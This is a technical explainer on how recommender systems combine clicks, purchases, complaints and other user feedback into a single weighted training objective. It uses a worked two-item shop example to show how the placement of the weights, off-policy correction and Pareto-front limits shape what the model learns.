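# Combining clicks, purchases and other user feedback into one training objective: how the weights shape what a recommender learns

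## Many kinds of feedback, one number to optimise

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large stock to show a particular user. The items can be products, videos, songs, posts or advertisements. Large platforms may hold billions of items, so they select in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, describes a typical sequence. The platform removes items that break its rules, makes a first selection of candidates using little computation, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the resulting order, for example so that one source does not fill the whole screen.

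User feedback matters most at the scoring step. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to click on, buy or complain about each candidate. A formula then combines these predictions into one score, and the platform sorts the candidates by it. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) describes a current version, in which one model estimates the chances of a purchase, a long view, a like and a follow, and a second model combines them. *GRADE* (2025) describes the same two steps in a content platform's shopping service, with weights that differ from user to user.

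The score has to be a single number because a list has only one order. If the model expects more clicks on one product and more purchases on another, it can rank them only if somebody has decided, explicitly or by default, how many clicks a purchase is worth.

### What platforms record

The first recommenders relied on ratings from users. GroupLens, which filtered Usenet discussion groups in the 1990s, let users rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix had them rate films with stars. According to *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, getting users to rate every post or film was hard, so designers turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product.

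The ratings that did come in were less informative than they looked. YouTube's 2009 post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* showed that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars, which left little to rank by. At Netflix, some subscribers gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more often (MacRumors, 2017). Netflix replaced stars with thumbs that year. Ratings activity rose 200% in its tests, according to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, but the company's Todd Yellin told journalists that ratings now counted for less because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". The documentary example doesn't quite prove that, because stars may show what a viewer admires and viewing hours what the same viewer wants on a tired evening. It isn't obvious which a recommender should serve.

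Researchers call ratings and survey answers explicit feedback, because the user states a preference. They call clicks and viewing time implicit feedback, because the system has to infer the preference. This distinction has become less clear. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that many clicked or skipped on purpose to influence what the feed would show them next.

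A *feedback channel* is one kind of recorded user response, explicit or implicit. A big platform has dozens of them. The dataset of the *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, includes watch duration, completion, likes and comments for short videos; clicks, cart additions and purchases for the company's shop; clicks and conversions for advertising; and follows, among other things, for live streams. These channels differ in ways that matter when they are added together.

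**Frequency.** Two public datasets give an idea of how widely the number of showings varies. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) released six months of records from the short-video service of the Russian network VK, with 40.8 billion showings. *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) released a sample of 84 million showings from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao.

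| Response | Per 1,000 showings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a product | 40 | Ma and colleagues |
| Like | 29 | Poslavsky and colleagues |
| Opening the comments | 12 | Poslavsky and colleagues |
| Share | 6.4 | Poslavsky and colleagues |
| Bookmark | 1.0 | Poslavsky and colleagues |
| Dislike | 0.3 | Poslavsky and colleagues |
| Purchase | 0.2 | Ma and colleagues |

Taobao users click about 190 times for every purchase. Rates also vary widely between platforms for nominally the same kind of feedback. VK's users pressed like about a hundred times for each dislike, while the ratio in the music data of *Yambda-5B* (2025) is closer to eight to one. A weight that works on one service therefore may not work on another.

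**Delay.** A click comes within seconds if it comes at all, but a purchase may take days. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) counted conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) for up to 12 days in advertising data from the company Criteo. A model that trains on yesterday's showings will treat a customer who buys next week as someone who didn't buy. Waiting the full 12 days gives correct labels, but for showings that are by then 12 days old. Keeping recent showings that have already led to a purchase and leaving out those still undecided makes the purchase rate look too high, because buyers enter the data early and non-buyers late. One standard model that Tejera Vicente and colleagues trained on such data predicted a conversion rate 3.8 percentage points too high on average, when the true rate was 4.9%.

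**Effort.** The more effort a response takes, the fewer users give it. *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a live-streaming dataset, has 25,403 questionnaire answers and 35.8 million viewing records, or about one answer for every 1,400 records. Complaints are scarce too. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines Kuaishou data in which only about 29% of users had given negative feedback on at least one video, and the average user in the filtered sample had watched more than 7,000. Platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop estimated that one or two percent of users ever adjust a control. YouTube gets around the shortage of survey answers by training a model on the ones it receives to predict an answer for every user and video. The predictions can then be combined with clicks and likes in a score, though they are based on answers from the kind of people who fill out surveys.

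YouTube's history shows that clicks and watch time don't always mean a user is satisfied. Its engineers first treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. In 2011 they noticed that someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click through several videos of fans talking about it before finding any tennis. They added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later they added surveys, because people also spend long evenings watching videos they regret. Partnership on AI similarly defines clickbait as content that users click but don't value.

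Purchases are usually firmer evidence, but Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that a purchase can be a gift or a disappointment. They add that a lack of response is the hardest to interpret, because a viewer who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places responses on four scales, from impulsive to deliberative, effortless to onerous, inferred to stated, and ambiguous to clear. It classes purchases as stated but ambiguous, because some are impulse buys. No kind of feedback in regular use is frequent, prompt and unambiguous, which is the main reason for combining several.

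*Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) tested how much the choice of feedback matters at the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus. Three models were trained to rank "similar items" on product pages, with identical features and equal amounts of data. They differed only in the response they had to predict: a click, an addition to the cart, or a purchase. A fourth group of visitors, the baseline, saw items ordered by similarity alone. Over twelve days, the click model did not significantly increase clicks over the baseline. The purchase model had a small but statistically significant drop in clicks, but it raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click model did.

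These results cover only one retailer and one kind of recommendation. Making the datasets the same size also removed the main advantage of clicks, their number. Weiss and colleagues report that extra click data had not helped their click model in earlier tests, but they expect the scarcity of purchases to matter more for a small shop.

### From many responses to one score

The *feedback vector* y = (y_1, ..., y_K) lists a user's responses, on all K channels, to one showing of one item. In a shop that records only clicks and purchases, (1, 0) means the user clicked but didn't buy, and (0, 0) means the user did neither.

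A model learns to predict such responses by lowering a *loss*, a number that grows as its predictions get further from what users did. For a yes-or-no response, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the model assigns probability p to a click, the loss is −log p when the user clicks and −log(1 − p) when the user doesn't. The average loss over many similar showings is lowest when p equals the true click rate, so the outputs of a model that trains well on this loss can be used as probabilities.

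The *policy* is the rule the recommender uses to choose what to show. It may be random. For example, a policy could show one product to a random 70% of visitors and another to the remaining 30%.

*Scalarisation* is any rule that turns several objectives into a single number to optimise. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, who built such systems at the social media company ShareChat, call it the most common approach in practice. The usual form is *linear weighting*, a weighted sum:

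S = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + ... + w_K y_K

A weight may be negative, as it normally is for complaints. When all weights are non-negative and sum to one, the rule is a *convex weighting*. The platform doesn't know y before it shows an item, so it uses predicted probabilities instead. This is valid for a weighted sum even when the channels depend on one another, as clicks and purchases do, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Many other formulas lack this property. For example, the expected product of two responses generally differs from the product of their expectations.

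An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The set of all such outcomes is the *Pareto front*. Moving along the front means giving up some of one objective to gain more of another, and the weights express how much of one the platform is willing to give up for a given gain in the other.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c does not change the ranking. Each item's score S(i) becomes cS(i), so if S(i) > S(j), then cS(i) > cS(j). Weights of 1 for a click and 20 for a purchase therefore rank items exactly as weights of 5 and 100 do, or as the convex weighting 1/21 and 20/21 does. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, and with two channels there is only one ratio. Here *weight ratio* usually means the purchase weight divided by the click weight.

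### A shop with two items

Suppose a shop has room to recommend one of two products. On average, a thousand showings of item A lead to 100 clicks and 2 purchases, while a thousand showings of item B lead to 40 clicks and 6 purchases. (Purchases are much more frequent here than in the Taobao sample, to keep the numbers readable.) Each item is better on one channel, so both choices are Pareto-optimal.

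Let a click have weight 1 and a purchase weight r, so that r is the weight ratio. The scores are

S(A) = 0.10 + 0.002r

S(B) = 0.04 + 0.006r

Item A leads by 0.06 on clicks, and item B leads by 0.004 on purchases. If a purchase has r times the weight of a click, the two scores are equal when 0.004r = 0.06, which gives r = 15. This is the *break-even ratio*, the weight ratio at which the preferred item changes.

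| Weight ratio r | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.046 | A |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.100 | A |
| 15 | 0.130 | 0.130 | tie |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.160 | B |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.640 | B |

Raising the weight ratio from 20 to 100 doesn't change which product the shop shows, but raising it from 14 to 16 does, because the break-even ratio is 15. That break-even ratio depends on click and purchase rates that the shop has to estimate, and the purchase rates are harder to estimate reliably because purchases are rare. If B's true purchase rate were 0.005 instead of 0.006, the gap between the two products' purchase rates would shrink to 0.003 and the break-even ratio would rise to 20.

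The table assumes that the shop knows all four probabilities and applies its weights only at the end. A real shop learns from logged feedback and can apply weights at any of four points between the log and the screen, so the first question is what a given weighting makes the model learn. The second is how much the exact weights matter when there are thousands of items and each pair has its own break-even ratio. The probabilities also describe a single visit. If buyers of B tend to come back next month and people who click on A tend not to, or the other way round, a ratio that suits today's visit may be wrong over a longer *horizon*, the future period over which the shop counts feedback.

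## Where the weights enter, and what each version learns

Once the shop has chosen a weight ratio and has a log of past showings, it can use the weights in four ways. It can fit one output to clicks and purchases together. It can train a separate predictor for each response and weight the predictions when a visitor arrives. It can train a model to repeat past recommendations, counting each one in proportion to the feedback it received. Or it can look for the policy with the highest expected weighted feedback. These methods can recommend different items even with the same log and weights.

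The differences are easiest to see if we assume a log so large that observed rates equal true probabilities, and a model flexible enough to give any output for any combination of visitor and item. Neither assumption holds in practice, and some of the results below change when several channels share a model of limited capacity.

If p_k(i) is the probability that a given visitor responds on channel k when the shop shows them item i, the score from the previous section is S(i) = w_1 p_1(i) + ... + w_K p_K(i).

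### One output for all channels

In the simplest construction, the model produces a single number f for each item, and the training loss compares that number with every channel at once. If W is the sum of the weights, the expected log loss for item i is

−S(i) log f − (W − S(i)) log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = S(i)/W, the weighted average of the channel probabilities. Squared loss has the same optimum. Dividing every score by W doesn't change their order, so the model ranks items as the weighted sum does. At a weight ratio of 10, item A scores 0.12/11 = 0.0109 and item B scores 0.10/11 = 0.0091. At a ratio of 20, the scores are 0.0067 for A and 0.0076 for B, so B ranks first.

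A's output of 0.0109 is the chance of a positive response if someone first picks a channel at random, with purchases ten times as likely to be picked as clicks. It is neither A's click rate nor its purchase rate.

A model's output depends on the weights used in training, so changing their ratio normally means training a new model. Wilm, Normann and Stepprath (2024), in *Pareto Front Approximation for Multi-Objective Session-Based Recommender Systems*, avoided this retraining at the German online retailer OTTO. Their model also has one score per item, fitted to a click loss and an order loss with non-negative weights that sum to 1. They drew new weights at random throughout training and gave them to the model as an extra input, so that staff could set the weights afterwards. With all the weight on clicks, the model ranked the next clicked item in its top 20 slightly less often than a click-only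 model on two public datasets, and slightly more often on a third. In a live test with four groups of visitors, settings that favoured orders brought higher conversion rates, and settings that favoured clicks brought higher click rates.

### One head per channel

A *head* is the part of a shared model that predicts one particular feedback channel. With a click head f_1 and a purchase head f_2, the training loss is

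w_1 L_1(f_1) + w_2 L_2(f_2)

where L_1 and L_2 are the log losses for clicks and purchases. The weight w_2 multiplies only the purchase loss, and multiplying a loss by 20 doesn't move its minimum. Each head therefore learns its own channel's probability whatever the weights are, as long as they are positive. For item A the heads learn 0.10 and 0.002.

Suppose the shop trains with a purchase weight of 20 and then ranks each item by adding its click and purchase predictions. A gets 0.102 and B gets 0.046, so A wins, although B should win if a purchase counts 20 times as much as a click. The training weight has had no effect on the ranking. To make purchases count for more, the shop has to multiply the purchase prediction by 20 when it ranks the items.

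*Score fusion* combines separate predictions into one ranking score at that later stage. Jeunen and colleagues cite public descriptions of this procedure at Facebook and TikTok, and Twitter, now X, has published the weights it uses. A platform that works this way has two sets of weights, one in the training loss and one in the ranking formula. With ample data and model capacity, only the ranking weights determine how much a click counts relative to a purchase.

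Staff can change fusion weights without retraining anything, but the weights work as intended only if the predictions are accurate in absolute terms. The delayed-feedback model from the previous section, for example, overstated conversion rates by a factor of almost 1.8. If the shop's purchase head inflated every item's rate by that factor, a weight ratio of 10 would act like a ratio of about 18. The break-even ratio is 15, so the shop would show B even though its chosen weights favour A.

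### Combining labels or combining scores

Product search engines face the same choice between combining feedback before training and combining predictions afterwards. In *Multi-Objective Ranking Optimization for Product Search Using Stochastic Label Aggregation* (2020), Carmel, Haramaty and colleagues at Amazon used two labels for each product in a voice-shopping service: whether human judges found it relevant to the query, and whether customers bought it. For score fusion, they trained one ranking model per label and added the weighted scores. For *label aggregation*, they merged each product's labels into one and trained a single model on it.

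The obvious way to merge labels is a weighted sum. This is a problem for ranking models that learn from pairs of products, because the simplest version penalizes every wrongly ordered pair equally, however far apart the merged labels are. If the judges call both products relevant, the purchase label therefore determines which should come first, even if its weight is one in a million.

Carmel and colleagues prove the point with a log of 100 examples:

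- In 91 examples, the query brings up products a and b. Product a always has the better purchase label. The relevance labels tie in 90 examples and favour b in one.
- In the other nine, a different query brings up products c and d. Product c always has the better purchase label. The relevance labels tie in five examples and favour d in four.

One reasonable compromise puts a above b, because the relevance labels almost never rank b higher, and d above c, because they rank d higher nearly half the time. No fixed rule for merging the two labels produces that ranking. If purchases break relevance ties, the model puts a first for one query and c first for the other, because most examples for both queries are ties. If the rule breaks ties the opposite way, both orders flip. If it leaves ties as ties, only the examples with conflicting labels remain, and any rule settles those the same way for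 both queries.

Carmel and colleagues' remedy is *stochastic label aggregation*. For each training query, they draw one label at random, relevance with probability α and purchase with probability 1 − α, and train on that label alone. A model's expected loss is then α times its relevance loss plus 1 − α times its purchase loss. In the example, any α between about 0.69 and 0.99 gives the compromise. They also prove that the method can reach every model that no random mixture of models beats. The method is closely related to the single-output construction, since drawing a channel at random gives the same loss on average as weighting the channels' losses.

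Drawing labels at random also works when most examples have only one label, whereas summing them requires both. In the larger of the two voice-shopping datasets, with 3.8 million products listed under 360,000 queries, about 70% of the products had a purchase label and only 30% had a relevance label.

On the two datasets with complete labels, summing reached only a small part of the range of trade-offs that random drawing covered. It reached less when the relevance labels were coarser, as expected if ties are the problem. Score fusion covered the whole range, but its rankings were mostly worse than those from random drawing. The best method was a hybrid in which two separately trained models supplied scores to a small model that learned from randomly drawn labels.

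This is weak evidence against score fusion in general. Carmel and colleagues added together scores from ranking models, whose outputs have no fixed scale, whereas a head trained on log loss outputs a probability. Their main experiments also used very small decision trees, and the hybrid's lead over plain random drawing shrank as the trees got larger. In *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces* (2017), Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski describe an older experiment in which combining models worked better than combining labels.

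Google researchers have since come out in favour of combining labels. Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, studied models that maximise AUC, a common measure of ranking quality. For purchases, AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one showing with a purchase and one without, in which the model scores the showing with the purchase higher. If a shop maximises a weighted sum of the click AUC and the purchase AUC, the best possible model does rank by a weighted sum of probabilities, but with different weights from the ones the shop chose. Each chosen weight a_k turns into

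a_k / (m_k (1 − m_k))

where m_k is the channel's overall response rate. The extra factor appears because each AUC is an average over its own pairs, and a rare response has fewer pairs to share the weight.

In the two-item shop with equal exposure, the overall rates are 7% for clicks and 0.4% for purchases. Equal weights on the two AUCs therefore act like a purchase-to-click weight ratio of 16.3, which is just above the break-even ratio of 15, so B ranks first. Equal weights in the single-output log loss would put A far ahead. On Taobao, where clicks outnumber purchases by about 190 to one, equal AUC weights would act like a ratio of roughly 180.

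Lukasik and colleagues avoid the hidden factor by summing the labels and penalizing each misordered pair in proportion to the difference between the two sums. The best model then ranks by the plain sum of the probabilities. The practical difference was modest when they predicted which bank customers had a mortgage and which had a loan. Summing the labels gave AUCs of 0.616 for mortgages and 0.562 for loans, while summing the AUCs gave 0.626 and 0.555.

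The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The label sums that failed at Amazon did not account for how far apart two labels were, while the proportional charge does. Applied to Carmel and colleagues' 100 examples, it produces the missing compromise whenever relevance has between 2.25 and 91 times the weight of purchases, the same range as for random drawing. Whether the loss reflects the size of label differences matters more than whether the shop combines labels or losses.

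### Weighting logged choices by their reward

A model can also learn directly which item to choose. It assigns each item i a probability π(i), with probabilities summing to one, and trains on the logged items. For each logged example, the *reward-weighted loss* is −R log π(i), where the reward R = w_1 y_1 + ... + w_K y_K is the example's scalarised feedback. A showing with no feedback adds nothing to the loss. If a purchase has ten times the weight of a click, a showing with both counts eleven times as much as one with only a click.

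Let e(i) be item i's share of past showings. The expected loss is the sum over all items of −e(i) S(i) log π(i). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one item to another can't help, so e(i)S(i)/π(i) must be the same for every item. This gives

π(i) = e(i) S(i) / (e(1) S(1) + ... + e(n) S(n))

The learned policy is proportional to past exposure times expected reward. Štrupl and colleagues prove the same formula for a more general setting in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021).

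If the shop showed A and B equally often in the past, exposure doesn't affect the result. The policy shows A 0.12/0.22 = 55% of the time at a ratio of 10, and 0.14/0.30 = 47% of the time at a ratio of 20. But if A had 90% of past showings, the policy still shows it 89% of the time at a ratio of 20, even though B is the better item at that ratio. No choice of positive weights would make the policy favor B. Even if only purchases counted, A would get 75% of the showings, because its ninefold advantage in exposure outweighs B's threefold advantage in purchase rate.

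*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls a model resistant to exposure bias if, given unlimited data, its rankings don't depend on past exposure. The reward-weighted loss doesn't meet this definition. The single-output and separate-head constructions meet it in the two-item shop, because showing A more often adds examples without changing the average response. They may not meet it when a page shows several items, since an item that used to appear next to popular alternatives will have collected fewer clicks.

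*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses a reward-weighted loss to train a recommender built on a large language model. The model reads a member's viewing history as text and scores every title in the catalogue. Separate reward models assign a weight to each training example, which is an engagement such as a long play or a thumbs-up. Some reward models estimate how strongly an engagement is associated with later outcomes, such as members returning or exploring more of the catalogue. Others shift the balance between films, series, games and live events.

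Under the formula above, doubling the weight of every game doubles each game's odds against each film, so a game overtakes only those films that were less than twice as likely as the game before. The formula also implies that a title Netflix promoted heavily will have more engagements in the log, and weighting by reward doesn't by itself separate the effect of promotion from the title's appeal.

In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec improved the company's core online metric by 0.006% over the existing ranker, a tiny but statistically significant gain. Its final training stage used about a fortieth of the existing ranker's labelled examples. The test compared two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward weights. Li and colleagues at Netflix chose the reward-weighted loss because it was simple and stable and needed little compute. Reinforcement learning,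 in which a model tries out choices and adjusts towards those with higher rewards, brought further gains in preliminary experiments, but they left it for later because of the compute needed for training.

*OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, weights logged clicks, cart additions and orders by their value and also gives the model an instruction that names the response to aim for. In the two-item shop, with equal exposure and assuming that every buyer clicks first, the instruction "order" would lead the model to show B 75% of the time, and "click" would lead it to show A 74% of the time. All examples under one instruction have the same weight, so with ample data and capacity the weights don't affect what the model learns, as with separate heads. Adding the weights did help JD.com's model slightly. Its top 512 candidates included an item the user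 engaged with in 43.82% of tests, up from 43.55%, though two of the ranking measures didn't change. A gain of that size is plausible for a model with limited capacity and few orders to learn from.

### Maximising the expected reward

A policy's expected reward is the sum of π(i)S(i) over all items, which is a weighted average of their scores. An average can't exceed the highest score, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring item, regardless of past exposure.

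| Weight ratio | Share of A, reward-weighted loss, equal exposure | Share of A, maximum expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 100% |
| 10 | 55% | 100% |
| 15 | 50% | any split |
| 20 | 47% | 0% |
| 100 | 32% | 0% |

The reward-weighted policy changes gradually with the weights, while the reward-maximising policy stays the same until the ratio crosses 15 and then switches completely. At a ratio of 10, the 55:45 split earns 0.111 per showing instead of 0.12, about 8% less. But splitting the showings lets the shop keep collecting data on B, which is useful if its estimates are uncertain or visitors' tastes change. A shop that trains with the reward-weighted loss but always displays the most probable item loses this benefit. If both items were shown equally often in the past, it displays the same item as the reward-maximising policy. If they weren't, it may display the wrong one.

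Maximising expected reward from old logs requires correcting for the policy that chose the logged items. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues at YouTube multiplied each example's reward by π(i)/e(i), the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old policy's. Dividing by e(i) cancels the item's frequency in the log, leaving the new policy's expected reward. Dividing by e(i) without multiplying by π(i) in the reward-weighted loss would also remove the effect of past exposure, but the learned probabilities would still be proportional to the scores, so at a ratio of 10 the shop would be back at 55%.

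The correction needs the probabilities with which earlier recommenders chose each video. YouTube hadn't recorded these, because several recommenders had filled the log and some chose without randomness. Chen and colleagues trained a second output to estimate them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), in a live test the correction nearly tripled the number of candidates from outside the historically top-ranked videos. This suggests that past exposure had been holding many videos back, but not that viewers liked the new candidates better.

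The method is least reliable for rarely shown items. If the old policy showed B once in a thousand visits and the new one shows it on almost every visit, each of the old showings counts almost a thousand times, and one chance purchase can decide the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns of this instability, but also notes that training without a correction is equivalent to assuming every item was certain to be shown. The method is still used, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends it to whole sessions by multiplying the probability ratios of successive recommendations.

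Retraining can also close the gap between the two policies. If the shop draws its recommendations from the reward-weighted policy and trains on the new log, the learned probabilities become the next round's exposure. After n rounds, each item's share is proportional to its original exposure times S(i)^n. With a ratio of 10 and equal initial exposure, A's share grows from 55% after one round to 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. With a ratio of 20 and A starting at 90%, B takes the lead in round 17. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the process converges to an optimal policy if all rewards are positive and every option starts with some probability. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) restates their result that the remaining shortfall eventually shrinks at least geometrically. The shop has to keep drawing at random, however. If it always displays the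 most probable item, A gets every showing in the second example from the first round on, and B never takes the lead.

### Complaints and other negative weights

Suppose the shop adds a complaint channel with a weight of −50. A gets three complaints per thousand showings and B gets one. At a purchase weight of 10, the scores become

S(A) = 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03

S(B) = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05

This causes no difficulty in score fusion. A's score is below zero and B's is above, so the shop shows B. Maximising expected reward also works, because the expected reward always lies between the lowest and highest scores.

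In the reward-weighted log loss, the same weight can remove the minimum altogether. With equal exposure, the expected loss is

0.015 log π(A) − 0.025 log π(B)

As π(A) approaches zero, log π(A) falls without limit, and so does the loss. Each further tenfold cut in A's probability lowers the loss by about another 0.035. Training never converges, and it can keep reducing the loss by lowering A's probability instead of learning anything about the remaining items.

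A flexible model can push an item's probability towards zero in one situation even if the item's average score is positive. In a real log, almost every combination of visitor, history and moment occurs only once, so a single showing that ended in a complaint and no click has a negative weight that no other showing offsets.

Separate heads also fail if the complaint head has a negative weight in the training loss, because training then lowers the total loss by making that head predict complaints as badly as possible. The shop should train the head with a positive weight, like any other, and put the minus sign in the fusion formula.

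Netflix's reward models reduce the weight of undesirable behaviour in GenRec's ranking loss. The loss stays bounded as long as the weights don't go below zero. But the model ignores an example with zero weight, whereas a penalty would teach it to avoid the title.

Štrupl and colleagues also mention the option of shifting all rewards upwards until they are positive. This leaves the reward-maximising policy unchanged, because every score rises by the same amount, but it changes the result of a single round of reward-weighted training. A showing with a complaint and no other response has a reward of −50, so the shop would have to add at least 50 to every reward. Adding 50 raises the scores of A and B to 49.97 and 50.05, and the policy then shows A 49.96% of the time, almost as often as B.

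## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

When the shop maximised its weighted sum, it showed only A or only B, except at the tie. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with clicks per 1,000 showings on the horizontal axis and purchases on the vertical axis. Always showing A gives the point (100, 2), and always showing B gives (40, 6).

With a weight of 1 for a click and r for a purchase, a policy with c clicks and p purchases scores c + rp. All points with the same score lie on a straight line that falls by one purchase for every r clicks gained. Raising the score moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope, so the best policy is the last available point the line touches as the score rises. That point is A when r is small and the line is steep, and B when r is large and the line is flatter. At r = 15, the line is parallel to the segment from A to B and touches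 both points at once.

If both weights are positive, the last point touched is always Pareto-optimal. Suppose it weren't. Then another available policy would do at least as well on both channels and better on one. The extra clicks or purchases, multiplied by a positive weight, would give that policy a higher score, so the line would have touched it later. The argument works for any number of channels. (For complaints, count the showings without one, so that more is better.)

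A weight of zero weakens the guarantee. If clicks have zero weight, an item with 6 purchases and 10 clicks ties with B, and the shop may show it. Such an item is only *weakly Pareto-optimal*, meaning no alternative beats it on every channel.

### An item that no weights choose

Some Pareto-optimal items do not win under any weights. Suppose the shop adds item C, with 70 clicks and 3.5 purchases per 1,000 showings. C is Pareto-optimal among the three items because it gets more purchases than A and more clicks than B. To match A's score, C's 1.5 extra purchases must make up for 30 fewer clicks, which requires a purchase-to-click weight ratio of at least 20. To match B's score, its 30 extra clicks must make up for 2.5 fewer purchases, which requires a ratio of at most 12. No ratio meets both conditions, so C always scores below A or B.

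| Weight ratio | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| 12 | 124 | 112 | 112 | 118 |
| 15 | 130 | 130 | 122.5 | 130 |
| 20 | 140 | 160 | 140 | 150 |

C comes closest at a ratio of 15, but it is still 7.5 points behind. In the plot, it lies below the segment from A to B, which passes through 4 purchases at 70 clicks. Any straight line moving outward passes C while A or B is still ahead of it.

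If C had 4.5 purchases instead of 3.5, it would win at every ratio between 12 and 20. The shop would need a lot of data to tell these cases apart, because even after 16,000 showings, the standard error of a purchase rate of 4 per thousand is about 0.5 per thousand.

*On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) calls an outcome *supported* if some weighted sum selects it. It cites the result that an outcome is unsupported if and only if some mix of other Pareto-optimal outcomes beats it on every channel. C is unsupported because showing A 55% of the time and B 45% gives 73 clicks and 3.8 purchases, more of both than C.

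One half of the test holds because a mix's score is an average of its items' scores. If the mix outscores C at every ratio, then at each ratio at least one of A and B must outscore C too. For the other half, suppose no mix beats an item on every channel. Then the region of all mixes doesn't overlap the region of points that beat the item on every channel. Neither region has dents, so a straight line separates them, and its slope gives weights under which the item scores highest.

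The same limit appears when the objectives are training losses. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* on a synthetic problem with a non-convex Pareto front. A hundred runs with random weights failed to cover the front, while ten runs of their method, which directs each run to a different region, found solutions spread across it. Theorists have also proved that weighted sums can miss trade-offs in shared networks of limited capacity.

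### Mixing items

The shop can do better than C by randomising between A and B. If it shows each half the time, it averages 70 clicks and 4 purchases, which is as many clicks as C gets and more purchases. C is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so it doesn't matter that no choice of weights selects it.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) give a similar example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two, or choosing between them at random with equal probability, earns an average of 1.5 on each objective. Even if later rewards count for less, strict alternation beats the third action on both objectives, provided each step counts for more than half as much as the step before.

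Mixing fills in every dent in the plot and leaves a region with straight edges and corners. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the region has no dents even when each choice affects what happens next, as when a recommendation changes a user's later visits. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the region could be irregular in such problems. If policies can be random and only average outcomes matter, every Pareto-optimal outcome has the highest weighted score for some choice of weights, though others may tie with it.

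*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with K objectives, a mix of at most K non-random policies is enough for any scalarisation of the averages that improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. With clicks and purchases as the two objectives, the shop therefore never needs to mix more than two policies, however large its catalogue.

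However, averages can hide what happens to individual visitors. Suppose the shop wants each visitor to find something to browse and something to buy. It could rate a visitor's experience by the lower of two fractions, the click rate divided by A's and the purchase rate divided by B's. Showing only A gives 0.33, only B gives 0.40, and only C gives 0.58. If the shop picks A or B at random once per visitor and keeps that choice, the average rating is 0.37, far below C's. If it picks again at every showing, a visitor with many showings gets close to 0.67, which is above C's. Picking again makes no difference for a visitor who comes only once, since they see a single item.

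Randomising may also be unacceptable in itself. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment, where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a milder problem for websites. If a site chooses at random what each customer sees, its operator will have trouble explaining and answering for the result. If the shop has to pick one item and stay with it, C is back on the Pareto front, but no choice of weights will select it.

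### Why the choice jumps

Even a shop that can mix A and B can't use the weights to set the proportions, because its choice changes only at the break-even ratio. In the plot, changing r tilts the line, but the line keeps touching the same corner until it lies along the edge from A to B.

At that point every mix of A and B has the same weighted sum, so a learning algorithm may return any of them. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a corner of the region, and so does the slightest error in a weight that produces a tie. A shop that wants 70 clicks and 4 purchases therefore can't reliably get them by adjusting r.

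Their remedy is to add a term to the reward that is larger for more random policies, such as entropy, a standard measure of randomness. If the shop maximises expected reward plus α times entropy, each item's share of showings is proportional to exp(S/α), where S is its score per showing. With α = 0.02, A's share falls from 54% at a ratio of 10 to 37% at 15 and 21% at 20. The drawback is that C now gets some showings too. At a ratio of 15 it gets 26% of them, so the shop averages 70 clicks and 3.87 purchases instead of 4. A smaller α reduces this loss but makes the switch from A to B more abrupt.

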